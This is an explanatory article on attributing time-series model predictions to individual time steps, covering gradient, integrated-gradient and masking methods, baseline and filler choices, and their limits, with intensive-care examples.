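# Attributing predictions of sequence models to individual time steps: what per-step explanations can and cannot show

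## Time-series models and scores for individual time steps

A time series is a sequence of measurements in time order, such as a patient's heart rate minute by minute or a city's electricity demand hour by hour. Neural networks can classify and forecast such series, but a person cannot tell from a network's weights why it made a particular prediction. A common remedy is to give each time step, or position in the series, a score for its share in the prediction. Together these scores form a step attribution, which software usually draws as a heat map over the signal, with darker shades marking higher scores.

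### Tasks and models

Hospitals record several vital signs at once in intensive care, and the same records can be used for different prediction tasks. Harutyunyan, Khachatrian and colleagues (2017), in *Multitask Learning and Benchmarking with Clinical Time Series Data*, built a public benchmark from 42,276 intensive care stays, with 17 physiological variables per patient. In one task, the model classifies a whole series. It takes the first 48 hours of a stay and outputs a single probability that the patient will die in hospital. In another task, the model outputs a new probability every hour, starting four hours after admission, that the patient will die within the next 24 hours, using only the data that have arrived by then. About 13 percent of the stays in the 48-hour task ended in death, but only about 2 percent of the hourly cases are positive, so most of the hourly scores that someone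 might want explained are low. One task in the *HiRID-ICU-Benchmark* (2021) is to predict circulatory failure. A time point counts as positive if the patient is not in circulatory failure but enters it within the next 12 hours, and the model makes no prediction while a failure lasts.

A forecasting model predicts future measurements. In *VitalBench* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the model predicts a patient's vital signs during surgery over a stretch of future steps, using a window of past values and fixed facts such as the type of procedure. The data cover 4,183 surgeries at two medical centres. A forecaster outputs a number to explain for each channel at each future step, whereas the 48-hour classifier outputs only one.

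Most of this work uses three families of network. A recurrent network processes the series one step at a time. At each step it combines the new measurements with a vector carried over from the previous step, called the hidden state, and passes the updated vector on. In the simplest version the update is h(t) = σ(W·x(t) + U·h(t−1) + b), where x(t) holds the new measurements, W, U and b are learned numbers and σ is a fixed nonlinear function. An early measurement can affect the final prediction only if the hidden state retains some information about it through every later update. The LSTM, the variant that Harutyunyan and colleagues used, adds gates that control how much of the old state to keep.

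A convolutional network slides a short learned template along the series and, at each position, computes a weighted sum of the few values under it. Each further layer does the same to the previous layer's output, so its values can depend on a longer stretch of the series. Many classifiers of this type finish by averaging over all positions, as Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2023) describe in the survey *Interpretation of Time-Series Deep Models*.

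A transformer first cuts the series into units called tokens. For each token, it then computes a weighted average over the tokens in the window, using attention weights that it recomputes for every new input. The choice of token is fairly settled for text, but a time series has no natural one. *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (Chen and Wang, 2026) lists the options in use: a single time step, a patch of consecutive steps, the whole history of one channel, or a value rounded into one of a fixed set of bins. If a token covers a patch, all the steps in that patch share the same attention weights, and if it covers a channel's whole history, the weights do not distinguish between time steps at all.

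Transformers also underlie many pretrained forecasters, which developers train once on a large collection of series and then apply to new series without refitting. In a July 2026 snapshot of the GIFT-Eval leaderboard, covering 97 tasks, Chen and Wang found that Chronos-2, TimesFM-2.5 and Moirai-2.0 had about half the error of a forecast that repeats the last season (ratios of 0.485 to 0.516). The best statistical or neural baseline they compared had a ratio of 0.816. People will increasingly want these pretrained models explained, but the models have no coefficients that a statistician could interpret lag by lag.

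### The attribution matrix

The input is a matrix x with T rows, one for each time step, and D columns, one for each channel. A channel is one variable recorded over time, and the entry x[t,d] is the value of channel d at step t. The model is a function f that maps x to a prediction f(x). A step attribution is a second matrix of the same shape, whose entry φ[t,d] is a score for how much x[t,d] contributed to f(x). In *Encoding Time-Series Explanations through Self-Supervised Model Behavior Consistency*, Queen, Hartvigsen and colleagues require only that entries with higher scores matter more to the prediction.

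For the 48-hour mortality task this gives 48 × 17 = 816 scores, but the network receives more than 816 numbers. Staff take measurements at irregular times, so Harutyunyan and colleagues resampled the records to regular intervals and filled each gap with the last known value, or a preset "normal" value if there was none. They also added a flag for each variable showing whether its value at each step was measured or filled in. With the flags and the coded categories, each hour holds 76 numbers. A heat map over only the 17 variables omits the flags, so it misses anything the model infers from the fact that someone ordered a test.

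Scores may be signed. In the definition that *TimeSliver* (2026) adopts, a positive score measures how far a time point moves the prediction toward the predicted class, and a negative score measures how far it moves the prediction away. An unsigned score gives only the size of the effect. The difference matters when the score matrix is condensed. *Scaling Time Series Classification via XAI-Driven Data Reduction* (2026), for example, averages over all time points to get one score per channel. If a channel has a signed score of +0.4 at one hour and −0.4 at another, the two cancel in the average, which hides the channel's effect on the prediction at both hours.

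For a forecasting model, each attribution matrix explains one forecast value. Explaining a forecast of H future steps in D channels therefore takes H × D matrices, or a rule for merging them.

### Removing a step, and what goes in its place

Many methods start from the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes when one entry x[t,d] changes slightly and every other entry stays fixed. Others use a mask, a matrix of zeros and ones that marks which entries to keep and which to remove, and compare the predictions before and after removal. Because the network requires a number in every cell, each removed entry is replaced with a reference value, called the baseline. With a mask m and a baseline b, the altered input is m·x + (1 − m)·b, computed entry by entry.

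A series of zeros is the default replacement in most explanation software, according to *Scaling Time Series Classification via XAI-Driven Data Reduction*; the mean of the input samples is the other usual choice. The two are often the same, because researchers commonly rescale each channel to have mean zero before training. *Multi-Modal Contrastive Learning for Online Clinical Time-Series Applications* (2024) notes that filling a gap in such data with zero amounts to filling it with the population mean. A perfectly average blood pressure therefore gets a score of zero when a method masks it alone, because the replacement equals the original, even if that normal reading is what kept the predicted risk low.

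Replacement also creates off-data inputs, which are altered series unlike any in the model's training data. If the third value in a blood pressure trace of 82, 81, 80, 81 is replaced with 0, the result is a trace that no patient produces. The network still returns an output for it, but its training gives no reason to trust that output. Queen and colleagues make this objection to masking in general, because masking can change the shape of the series, and the response of a fixed, trained model may then shift unpredictably. A score computed this way mixes the importance of the missing value with the network's response to an unusual drop.

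How good such a score is depends on its purpose. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) separate two properties that researchers often conflate: faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the process by which the model reached its prediction, and plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation looks to a person. The paper is about language models, but its terms are now used well beyond them. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would do better with this system because the more plausible explanations would tell them when to trust the model, but none of the highlights would reflect what the model did. They conclude that people should not judge faithfulness by looking at explanations, because anyone who knew enough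 about how the model worked to do so would not need an explanation. They also doubt that any method will be perfectly faithful, and prefer to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree.

### From photographs to signals

Most attribution methods began in image analysis because visual concepts are more intuitive to people, according to *Time to Focus* (2022), a benchmark of such methods on time series. In *Explainable AI for Time Series Classification* (2022), Theissler, Spinnato and colleagues give the example of a heat map for the label "rooster" that highlights the comb, which anyone can see makes sense. They point out that a time series often means nothing to a viewer without domain knowledge. Even experts find heat maps on time series hard to interpret, as Schlegel (2021) remarks in *Time Series Model Attribution Visualizations as Explanations*. By Jacovi and Goldberg's standard, checking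 whether a heat map makes sense to a viewer tests only its plausibility. This check still catches gross errors in image analysis, such as a classifier that responds to the background, but it is a weak safeguard for time series.

A speckled map over a photograph of an animal still outlines the animal, but *TimeREISE* (2022) argues that the same noise over a time series can leave the viewer with very little information, and that a useful map needs some continuity from step to step. Many methods do nothing to provide this continuity, and *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) observes that the standard gradient methods score each cell on its own, without regard to its place in time. The colour channels of a photograph also have fixed roles and belong together, whereas heart rate and lactate differ in units, rhythm and possibly relevance.

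Redundancy is a harder problem. One minute of heart rate is nearly the same as the next, and Queen and colleagues note that the informative pattern often appears only over a longer stretch. If a single minute is masked, the neighbouring minutes still provide almost all of the same information, so the prediction hardly changes and the masked minute scores near zero. When every minute is scored this way, a half-hour that was decisive for the prediction can look unimportant. *TempShap* (Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues, 2026) reports that, for forecasting models, scores that test one input at a time give too little credit to inputs that can substitute for each other. To address this, it uses Shapley values, which divide credit among inputs by considering them in combination.

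### Three questions about one heat map

Suppose a heat map shows a dark band at hour 30 of a patient's record. A doctor may want to know whether the predicted risk would have been different if the values at that hour had been different, which is a question about the sensitivity of the output. An engineer checking the model may want to know what information the model took from that hour and how it used it. Either of them may actually want to know what caused the patient's outcome. These three questions are easy to confuse.

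Sensitivity to an input can differ from use of it, even in a model with only two inputs. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) considers a series in which the second reading is always a fixed multiple of the first. Suppose it is always double. Model A outputs the second reading. Model B outputs the second reading plus an extra term, the second reading minus twice the first. The extra term is zero on every series that can occur, so the two models always give the same output. But the gradient with respect to the first reading is 0 for A and −2 for B. In the paper's experiments, all eight methods tested on a model of type B, four based on gradients and four that replace parts of the input, gave the first reading a non-zero score.

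The paper counts this as failure because it requires models that agree on all realistic data to receive the same scores. That requirement is open to dispute. The score of −2 correctly describes how B would respond to an altered first reading, and B's formula does contain a term that A's lacks. But the score misleads someone who wants to know what B's predictions on real series depend on, because the extra term contributes nothing on those series. The underlying idea is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Jacovi and Goldberg identify this as an assumption behind much of the work on faithfulness and leave open whether it is valid.

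Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025), in *A global log for medical AI*, logged every prediction that BEACON made for 212 patients over 114 days in the intensive care unit of the University Hospital of Bern. BEACON is a model that warns of circulatory and respiratory failure. They grouped the predictions from the eight hours before a circulatory failure by the time since the patient's last lactate test, a blood test that is part of the definition of circulatory failure. The mean predicted risk was 0.18 when the test was less than two hours old and 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old. They infer that the model partly uses recent testing as a proxy for clinicians' concern.

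That is a plausible account of what information the model uses, but the averages come from different records, which may differ in more than the age of the test. Measuring the output's sensitivity would require changing the age of the test in a single record and leaving the rest alone. Neither finding would be about the patients' health. All of them were within hours of circulatory failure, and a clinician who took the falling score for recovery would have been badly wrong. A step attribution could correctly put great weight on the missing test, but it would not follow that ordering the test changes the patient's condition. Chen and Wang insist on the same distinction in economics, where knowing that one series helps to forecast another does not reveal the effect of a policy intervention.

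In Bern, the model may also influence its own inputs. Lactate testing rose from 60 to 74 percent in the four hours after a BEACON alarm, compared with control periods. Doctors may have ordered the tests to confirm the warning, but Noori and colleagues do not claim that the alarms caused the increase, since a patient's visible deterioration could have led to both the alarm and the test.

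## Crediting steps by gradients

The simplest way to fill the score matrix is with gradients. One backward pass through a trained network computes the gradient for every input cell, and gradient saliency scores each cell by the absolute value of its gradient. In a model that is a weighted sum of its inputs, a cell's gradient is its coefficient. Analysts debugging such models usually look at the coefficient times the input value, and the corresponding product, gradient times input, is a common score for deep networks.

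A gradient measures only how the output responds to very small changes in the input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) shows the problem with a one-input network, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so x gets no credit, although nothing else could have raised the output. A mortality model can behave the same way. If a patient's lactate is so high that the predicted risk has levelled off, a slightly different value would not change the prediction, so the saliency map gives lactate no credit.

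### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed integrated gradients as a remedy. The method starts from a whole baseline series b and moves to x in a straight line, so that at any moment every cell has covered the same fraction α of its distance. It averages the gradient over this path and multiplies the average by the distance that the cell moved:

φ[t,d] = (x[t,d] − b[t,d]) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(b + α(x − b))/∂x[t,d] dα

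In the ReLU example with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. The average gradient is ½ and the distance from the baseline is 2, so x gets a credit of ½ × 2 = 1, the whole change in the output.

The scores always sum to f(x) − f(b). This property, called completeness, follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, since the change in the output along the path is the sum of the individual cells' contributions. If a mortality model outputs 0.30 for a patient and 0.10 for the baseline, the scores sum to 0.20, and a score of 0.05 means five percentage points of risk. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) says that completeness "grounds the meaning of the magnitude and sign of attributions". Completeness can also be used to check the numerical approximation. Software replaces the integral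 with a sum over a limited number of points, and Sundararajan and colleagues recommend adding points until the scores sum to nearly f(x) − f(b). They usually needed 20 to 300 points to get within 5 percent, but 100 to 1,000 for a translation network built on LSTMs.

Scores can add up to the right total and still be divided wrongly among the cells. Sundararajan and colleagues justified their division with axioms rather than experiments, because they could think of no test that would separate a faulty attribution method from a faulty model or from the effects of unnatural inputs. Sensitivity requires that if the input and the baseline differ in a single cell and give different outputs, that cell gets a non-zero score. Implementation invariance requires identical scores for two networks whose outputs agree on every possible input. (Models A and B in the previous section agree only on realistic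 series, so their scores can differ under this axiom.) Integrating the gradient along any smooth path from b to x satisfies both axioms and completeness. The straight line is the only path that also gives equal credit to two cells that have equal values and play interchangeable roles in the function.

That uniqueness holds only among methods that use a single path. If the output is min(x1, x2), the input is (1, 3) and the baseline is (0, 0), integrated gradients gives the full credit of 1 to x1, because x1 is the smaller value all along the line from the baseline to the input. Switching the inputs from their baseline values to their actual values one at a time, and averaging over the two orders, gives each input ½. Both methods treat interchangeable inputs alike and reach the right total, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that it is "somewhat subjective" to prefer either result.

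### The choice of baseline

The baseline also changes the split, and it can reverse a ranking. Suppose a model multiplies the values at two time steps, f = x1·x2, and these values are 2 and 3, so the output is 6. On the path from (0, 0), the input is (2α, 3α). The gradient for step 1 is the current value of step 2, which averages 1.5, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a credit of 3. The gradient for step 2 averages 1 over a distance of 3, which also gives 3. From (1, 1), the gradient for step 1 averages 2 over a distance of 1, and that for step 2 averages 1.5 over a distance of 2, so the credits are 2 and 3. Two more baselines show how far the scores can move:

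| Baseline | Output at baseline | Credit to step 1 | Credit to step 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| (0, 2) | 0 | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| (4, 1) | 4 | −4 | 6 | 2 |

All of these rows are correct, but each compares the same input with a different alternative. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) counts this as a possible advantage of an explicit baseline, because it makes clear which comparison the scores describe.

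Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline that gives an output near zero and carries no signal, such as a black image for a network that recognises objects. In the table, (0, 0) and (0, 2) both give an output of zero, so both meet the first criterion. The second is hard to meet in a time series. Getnet, Tasissa and Dargie (2026) point out in *Shift-Invariant Feature Attribution in the Application of Wireless Electrocardiograms* that an all-zero electrocardiogram (ECG, a recording of the heart's electrical activity) matches no physiological condition. Zero can also carry information. *Constructing sensible baselines for Integrated Gradients* (2024), a paper on particle physics, gives the example of an angle between −π and π, for which zero is a particular direction.

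Like masking, integrated gradients also gives a score of zero to any reading that equals its baseline. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) writes the score as the product of the distance from the baseline and the accumulated gradient, and for such a reading the distance is zero.

Getnet and colleagues trained a network to infer physical exertion from the ECG, and they use a resting ECG as the baseline because cardiologists make the same comparison. But the two recordings may start at different points in the heartbeat. If a peak in the baseline falls on a flat stretch of the target, the distance x − b is large there for reasons unrelated to exertion, and those steps receive spurious credit. Sliding the resting trace through one heartbeat and keeping the position where it best matches the target aligns the starting points, but not the heart rates. If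 the heart beats 60 times a minute at rest and 150 times during a run, most beats in a longer segment will still be misaligned, and halfway along the path from b to x the network receives a blend of two rhythms, which is unrealistic even though the baseline is a real ECG.

The baseline matters less for some purposes, such as ranking input channels. *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026) explains a classifier that separates 70 patients with depression from 70 healthy people by their brain waves. The researchers averaged the absolute integrated-gradients scores over time, then ranked the 19 electrodes. The order was much the same with a zero baseline as with an alternative. The scores for individual moments were unstable across subjects and training runs, and the researchers dropped them from the main analysis. The result is therefore reassuring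 about which electrodes matter, but it is little evidence about which time steps do.

Some methods average over many baselines. Expected gradients, one of the remedies that *FRInGe* (2026) reviews, draws baselines from a reference distribution, usually the data. In the product example, averaging over (0, 0) and (1, 1) gives credits of 2.5 and 3, which sum to the output of 6 minus the average baseline output of 0.5. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) instead draws its baselines from the straight line between b and x, so the scores sum to f(x) minus the average output along that line, rather than to f(x) − f(b). Averaging makes the scores less dependent on any one baseline, but someone still has to choose the distribution. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude that every such method rests on assumptions of this kind, and they want studies to report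 these assumptions alongside the heat map.

### Vanishing saliency in recurrent networks

Because a standard recurrent network carries information forward only in its hidden state, the gradient for a measurement at step t is a product with one factor for every later step:

∂f/∂x(t) = ∂f/∂h(T) · ∂h(T)/∂h(T−1) · … · ∂h(t+1)/∂h(t) · ∂h(t)/∂x(t)

If each step passes back 90 percent of the gradient, only 0.7 percent (0.9⁴⁷) reaches hour 1 of a 48-hour record. Ismail, Gunady and colleagues named this effect vanishing saliency in *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019). According to their derivation, the share that survives in an LSTM depends mainly on the forget gate, which ranges from 0 (erase the old state) to 1 (keep all of it). If each step passed back 99 percent, 62 percent would reach hour 1, so the severity depends on the gate values in the trained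 model.

Ismail and colleagues tested this on artificial series with 100 steps and 100 channels of random noise. They added 1 to a block of cells in one class and subtracted 1 from the same block in the other. With the block in the middle of the series, the LSTM classified 98.6 percent of the examples correctly, so it must have used the block, yet its saliency map had an overlap score of 0.000. With the block near the end, the score was 0.019. The result for a block at the start is less informative because accuracy was 53.4 percent, close to guessing, so the network had not learned the signal.

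Their fix, input-cell attention, changes the LSTM's input. At each step, the cell receives several weighted mixtures of all the measurements so far, instead of only the current measurement, and the network learns the weights. This connects the last step directly to every earlier measurement, so the gradient doesn't have to pass through the whole chain. The overlap score for the middle block rose to 0.124. That is still low, but even a perfect outline of the block would score below 1, because the measure compares the map with the absolute values of the whole series, including noise.

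An experiment on brain scans gave better evidence that the original maps had missed something. Each recording covered a task and the rest period after it, and the network had to identify the task. A model trained on the rest period alone did no better than chance, yet more than 70 percent of the features in the LSTM's top-scoring tenth came from that period. Removing that tenth lowered the LSTM's accuracy by only 2 percent. When Ismail and colleagues instead removed the features ranked highest by the network with input-cell attention, the standard LSTM's accuracy fell by 6 percent, so it had been relying on parts of the recording that its own gradients ranked low.

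Input-cell attention is of little help to a hospital that already runs an LSTM, because it requires training a different network, and the resulting map explains that network, not the one in use. Transformers have also made it less necessary, because attention creates a direct path from each input position to the output (*Deep Learning for Physicists*, 2026).

A small gradient at an early step can also correctly indicate that the model makes little use of that step. In *Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2025) proved that in a newer family of recurrent models, which includes Mamba, the gradient for an earlier input shrinks exponentially with its distance from the output. To test whether the models really forget, they fed them small images as sequences of 1,024 pixels and added noise. Noise in the last 32 pixels cut Mamba's accuracy from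 67.4 to 12.6 percent, while noise in the first 32 cut it only to 65.8, so Mamba did make little use of the early pixels. A saliency map alone cannot show whether low values at early steps reflect real forgetting or a gradient that shrank during backpropagation, but altering those steps and running the model again can help to tell the two apart.

Integrated gradients is partly protected by completeness, which requires the scores to add up to the full change in the output between the baseline and the input. If the two differ only in the early steps, the scores of those steps must add up to the full change. When all the steps differ, completeness does not guarantee that the early ones receive the credit they should. Balestra, Li and Müller (2023), in *On the Consistency and Robustness of Saliency Explanations for Time Series Classification*, placed the same short window at the start, middle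 or end of a longer frame of noise. The latest steps tended to dominate the maps, including those from integrated gradients. They also measured whether the ranking of steps within the window stayed the same when the window moved. With integrated gradients on electricity demand data, the average rank correlation was 0.85 for an LSTM and 0.03 for a transformer. The LSTM's higher correlation may not mean its maps are better, because a map that always favours later steps would rank the steps in the same order wherever the window lay.

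### TIMING

*TIMING* (Jang, Kim and Yang, 2025) criticizes the straight path on two grounds when the baseline is zero, as it typically is for time series. Every intermediate input is then αx, a scaled-down copy of the whole series. Halfway along, a blood pressure trace of 82, 81, 80, 81 becomes 41, 40.5, 40, 40.5. The steps keep their proportions, so the method never measures how the model responds when the relationship between them is disrupted. The halved trace is also unlike real data, so gradients computed there may be unreliable.

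The first change is to hold some cells at their true values while the others move. A mask M has a 1 for each cell that moves and a 0 for each cell that stays fixed (the reverse of the convention in the previous section), and the input at point α becomes α(M·x) + (1 − M)·x. In the product example, if step 2 stays at 3 while step 1 rises from 0 to 2, the gradient for step 1 is 3 along the whole path, so step 1 gets a credit of 6 instead of 3.

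Since the result now depends on which cells stay fixed, the next change is to average over random masks, using for each cell only the masks in which it moves. If the other step in the product example stays fixed half of the time, each step's average credit is 4.5. Drawing every cell independently would scatter isolated true values among shrunken ones, so TIMING holds whole segments instead. The full procedure is as follows:

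1. Take the class that the model predicts, and set the baseline to zero.
2. For each of a set of values of α between 0 and 1, multiply the whole series by α.
3. Draw a fixed number of random segments, each within one channel, and restore the true values there.
4. Compute the gradient of the predicted class's probability at this altered series, and discard it for the restored cells.
5. After the last α, average the remaining gradients for each cell and multiply by the cell's actual value.

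Jang and colleagues show that drawing new segments for each α gives the same expected result as computing a full integral for every mask, so TIMING takes little more time than ordinary integrated gradients. By default it draws 50 segments of 10 to 48 steps. The paper's intensive care series are 48 steps long, so the longest segments restore a channel's entire history.

TIMING satisfies sensitivity and implementation invariance but not completeness. In the product example, the averaged credits sum to 9, although the output changed by only 6. A user can still compare scores within one map, but cannot read a score of 0.05 as five percentage points of risk. Jang and colleagues accept this loss in order to test each step in many contexts.

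The two complaints also conflict, because breaking the relationship between steps can itself make a series unrealistic. Jang and colleagues expect fewer off-data inputs because a trace that runs at half its height and then jumps to its true level is numerically closer to the original than one halved throughout. But no patient produces such a trace either. In their comparison, segment masks performed only slightly better than independent ones.

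### What the sign of a score adds

Integrated gradients and TIMING both produce signed scores. According to Jang and colleagues, most methods designed for time series give only the size of an effect, not its direction. Suppose a patient's lactate raised the predicted risk by 0.15 and a steady blood pressure lowered it by 0.10. An unsigned map shades both dark, so a doctor who wants to know why the risk is high could mistake the blood pressure for a warning sign.

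A plain gradient and an integrated gradients score can have opposite signs because they measure different things. A negative gradient for blood pressure means that a slightly higher pressure would lower the predicted risk. If the patient's pressure is below the baseline and the gradient stays negative along the path, integrated gradients multiplies two negative numbers and returns a positive score. This score means that the low pressure raised the predicted risk.

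The sign of a step's credit depends on the baseline. In the table above, step 1 gets +3 from (0, 0) and −4 from (4, 1), because its value of 2 is higher than the first baseline's and lower than the second's. Signs can also be wrong in practice. *TimeSliver* tests negative scores by removing the time points that carry them, which should raise the model's score for the class. For integrated gradients, removing 2 percent of the points raised the score by an average of 0.16 in brain-wave data but lowered it by an average of 0.12 in audio, with wide variation in both.

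## Crediting steps by masking them

Occlusion scores a time step by replacing a value at that step, running the model again and recording the change in the output. It doesn't need access to the network's internals, so an analyst can apply it to a model that only returns predictions, and vanishing gradients do not affect it. It takes one extra run per value, or 816 runs for 17 vital signs recorded hourly over 48 hours.

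The score depends on the replacement value, or filler. Suppose a model outputs the average of five readings, all equal to 10. Replacing one reading with zero lowers the output from 10 to 8, so the step scores 2. Replacing it with the average of its neighbours puts back a 10, so the step scores 0. The table adds other common fillers, for a channel whose training values have a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 2:

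| Filler | Value in the gap | Score of the step |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 2 |
| Training mean | 8 | 0.4 |
| Random noise with the training mean and spread | usually 4 to 12 | 0.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.4 |
| Blurred or interpolated neighbours | 10 | 0 |
| Draw from a learned generator | close to 10 | close to 0 |

The five steps are interchangeable, so they all get the same score. With the neighbour filler, each scores zero, although together they completely determine the output. The zero is correct only as a measure of what one reading adds to its neighbours. The zero filler compares the reading with a value that this channel may never take.

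A learned generator is a second network that fills in masked values with likely ones, so its mistakes affect the score. FIT and WinIT, two methods for models that update their predictions over time, use such generators. The same choice of filler arises in methods based on Shapley values, where the options are called marginal and conditional replacement.

### How much the filler matters in practice

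*TimeX++* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) measured how far masked series lie from real ones. On one artificial data set, the paper fitted a probability density to the original series and computed the average log-likelihood of the masked ones. This was about −37 when zeros or means replaced the masked values and −54 when noise did, so noise looked the least realistic. But by maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between two sets of series, noise was closer to the data than zeros were (0.024 against 0.077). So which simple filler counts as most realistic depends on the measure.

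Fillers that stay close to the original have a different fault, which Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call label leaking in *Explaining Time Series via Contrastive and Locally Sparse Perturbations*. Their example has two classes of series that both move away from zero halfway through. Filling with zeros or means distorts the shape of such a series. Blurring preserves the shape but also some of the information that identifies the class, so the model can still detect what the mask was supposed to hide.

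The filler can also change how important the same steps appear. On a data set of brain recordings with and without epileptic seizures, Liu, Wang and colleagues deleted the 10% of the input that each method ranked most important. With Dynamask, a method described below, the classifier's performance was 0.82 when they filled the gaps with means and 0.36 with zeros. Deleting a random 10% left it at 0.94 with either filler. On a data set of human activities, Dynamask's result was almost the same with both fillers (0.778 and 0.777), so a comparison of fillers on one data set is a poor guide to another.

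Masking many cells at once helps when several cells carry the same evidence. Suppose a model raises an alarm if lactate exceeds 4 in at least one of three hours, and it exceeds 4 in all three. Removing any single hour leaves the alarm on, so each hour scores zero. *TimeREISE* applies many random masks and scores each cell by the average output over the masks that kept it. If each cell has an even chance of being kept, the alarm sounds in every mask that keeps one of the three hours, but in only 7 out of 8 masks that keep an irrelevant cell, so the three hours score slightly higher. The method also varies the share of cells hidden and the width of the hidden patches, because an analyst rarely knows the best setting for either in advance. By default it multiplies the series by the mask, which amounts to filling hidden cells with zeros.

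### Dynamask

Random masks are a blunt tool, and several methods search for one good mask instead. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2021), in *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks*, adapted this idea from image analysis and called the result Dynamask. The mask M has an entry between 0 and 1 for each cell, where 1 leaves the value alone and 0 alters it as much as possible. For each series, the method searches for the mask that minimises

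error(M) + λₐ · ‖sort(M) − rₐ‖² + λ_c · Σ |m[t+1,d] − m[t,d]|

The error term measures how far the prediction on the altered series departs from the original prediction. The next term limits the area of the mask. It sorts all the mask entries by size and compares them with rₐ, a list in which a chosen fraction a of the entries are 1 and the rest are 0. This pushes the mask towards keeping that fraction of the cells, with entries close to 0 or 1. The last term penalises jumps in the mask between neighbouring time steps. λₐ and λ_c weight the two penalties. All mask entries start at 0.5, and λₐ typically grows a thousandfold during the search, so that the search first identifies which cells matter and then pushes the entries towards 0 or 1. To find the shortest explanation, the user repeats the search for several values of a and takes the smallest one that keeps the error below a threshold.

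Dynamask's main filler is a blur. It replaces each value with a weighted average of the same channel, with weight exp(−u²/2σ²) for a value u steps away. The width σ is a maximum width times (1 − m), so a lower mask entry means a wider blur. With σ = 1, a lone spike of 10 in a series of zeros drops to about 4, and if the mask also blurs the neighbouring steps, they rise to about 2.4. Much of the spike survives, which is the leak that Liu, Zhang and colleagues warn about. On a steady channel the blur changes nothing. Masking its cells then doesn't affect the error term, so a constant blood pressure scores zero even if the model depends on it. If a is larger than the prediction requires, the area term still pushes the mask to fill the quota, and the extra cells may be arbitrary.

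Crabbé and van der Schaar first tested Dynamask on a formula that adds up the squares of a few cells, so only those cells are relevant. They counted a cell as highlighted if its score, rescaled from 0 to 1, exceeded a threshold, and averaged precision and recall over all thresholds. Precision is the share of highlighted cells that are relevant, and recall is the share of relevant cells that are highlighted. With only five relevant time steps, Dynamask and integrated gradients both had a precision of 0.99, but recall was 0.68 for Dynamask and 0.14 for integrated gradients.

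The gap is less impressive than it looks, because recall averaged over all thresholds is the mean rescaled score of the relevant cells. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline gives each relevant cell its squared value and every other cell zero, which separates them perfectly. But most of those squares are much smaller than the largest one, so their rescaled mean is low. Dynamask gained its advantage by pushing scores toward 1.

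A harder test used an artificial three-channel series in which one of two channels determines the label at each step, depending on a hidden state, so a third of the cells were relevant. Dynamask marked 32 percent of cells as important, with a precision of 0.88 and a recall of 0.70. Integrated gradients marked 87 percent, with a precision of 0.56 and a recall of 0.78. Enguehard (2023), in *Learning Perturbations to Explain Time Series Predictions*, found faults in the published code and reran the experiment, and both rankings reversed. Integrated gradients now had the higher precision (0.92 against 0.71), and Dynamask had the higher recall (0.76 against 0.45).

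### Learning the filler

Enguehard objects that Dynamask's blur replaces a value using only nearby values. He imagines a series with regular spikes and a larger one at the end, which is the only one likely to matter. Blurring the third spike flattens it, and the model's prediction may change because the regular pattern is broken, making an ordinary spike appear important. A better replacement would be another ordinary spike, which the method could estimate from the rest of the series.

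His method, usually called extremal masks or Extrmask, therefore trains a small recurrent network, NN, to produce the filler while it searches for the mask. The altered series is m·x + (1 − m)·NN(x), and the quantity to minimise is

λ₁‖m‖₁ + λ₂‖NN(x)‖₁ + error

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values. The first term favours keeping few cells, and the error again compares the new prediction with the original one. Without the middle term there would be an easy way to cheat. NN could copy the input, the mask could drop to zero everywhere, and the prediction would stay the same while every step appeared unimportant. In Enguehard's tests on the hidden-state data, reducing λ₂ from 1 to 0.1 cut recall from 0.75 to 0.08.

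The remedy works against the purpose of the method. The middle term pulls the filler toward zero, but the ideal filler in the spike example is a spike. Liu, Zhang and colleagues plotted the fillers the method learned in one of their experiments and found them close to zero. Enguehard's own comparison also suggests that the learned filler contributed little. He tested explanations of a mortality model by replacing the top-ranked fifth of each patient's data with that patient's averages over time. This changed 1.9 percent of the predictions when the ranking came from extremal masks and 1.0 percent when it came from Dynamask. The figure was also 1.9 percent for a version of extremal masks with zeros in place of the network.

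He suggests that the difference comes from the values that replace masked data. Zero in these rescaled data is the average over all patients, whereas Dynamask uses the patient's own average. Many vital signs barely change over 48 hours, so substituting that average removes very little information. The two methods also limit the size of the mask differently, so the replacement values may not account for the whole difference.

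ContraLSP, the method of Liu, Zhang and colleagues, trains the filler to resemble a different kind of series. If a stretch of the series is irrelevant, even a filler that looks like the other class should leave the prediction unchanged. During training, the method sorts the fillers for all the samples into a similar and a dissimilar group, and a penalty draws each filler toward the dissimilar group. Another penalty keeps the fillers small, as in Enguehard's method. Each mask entry also passes through a gate that adds random noise during training and clips the result to between 0 and 1. A further network adjusts the gates to follow trends over time. The resulting mask is smooth and nearly binary.

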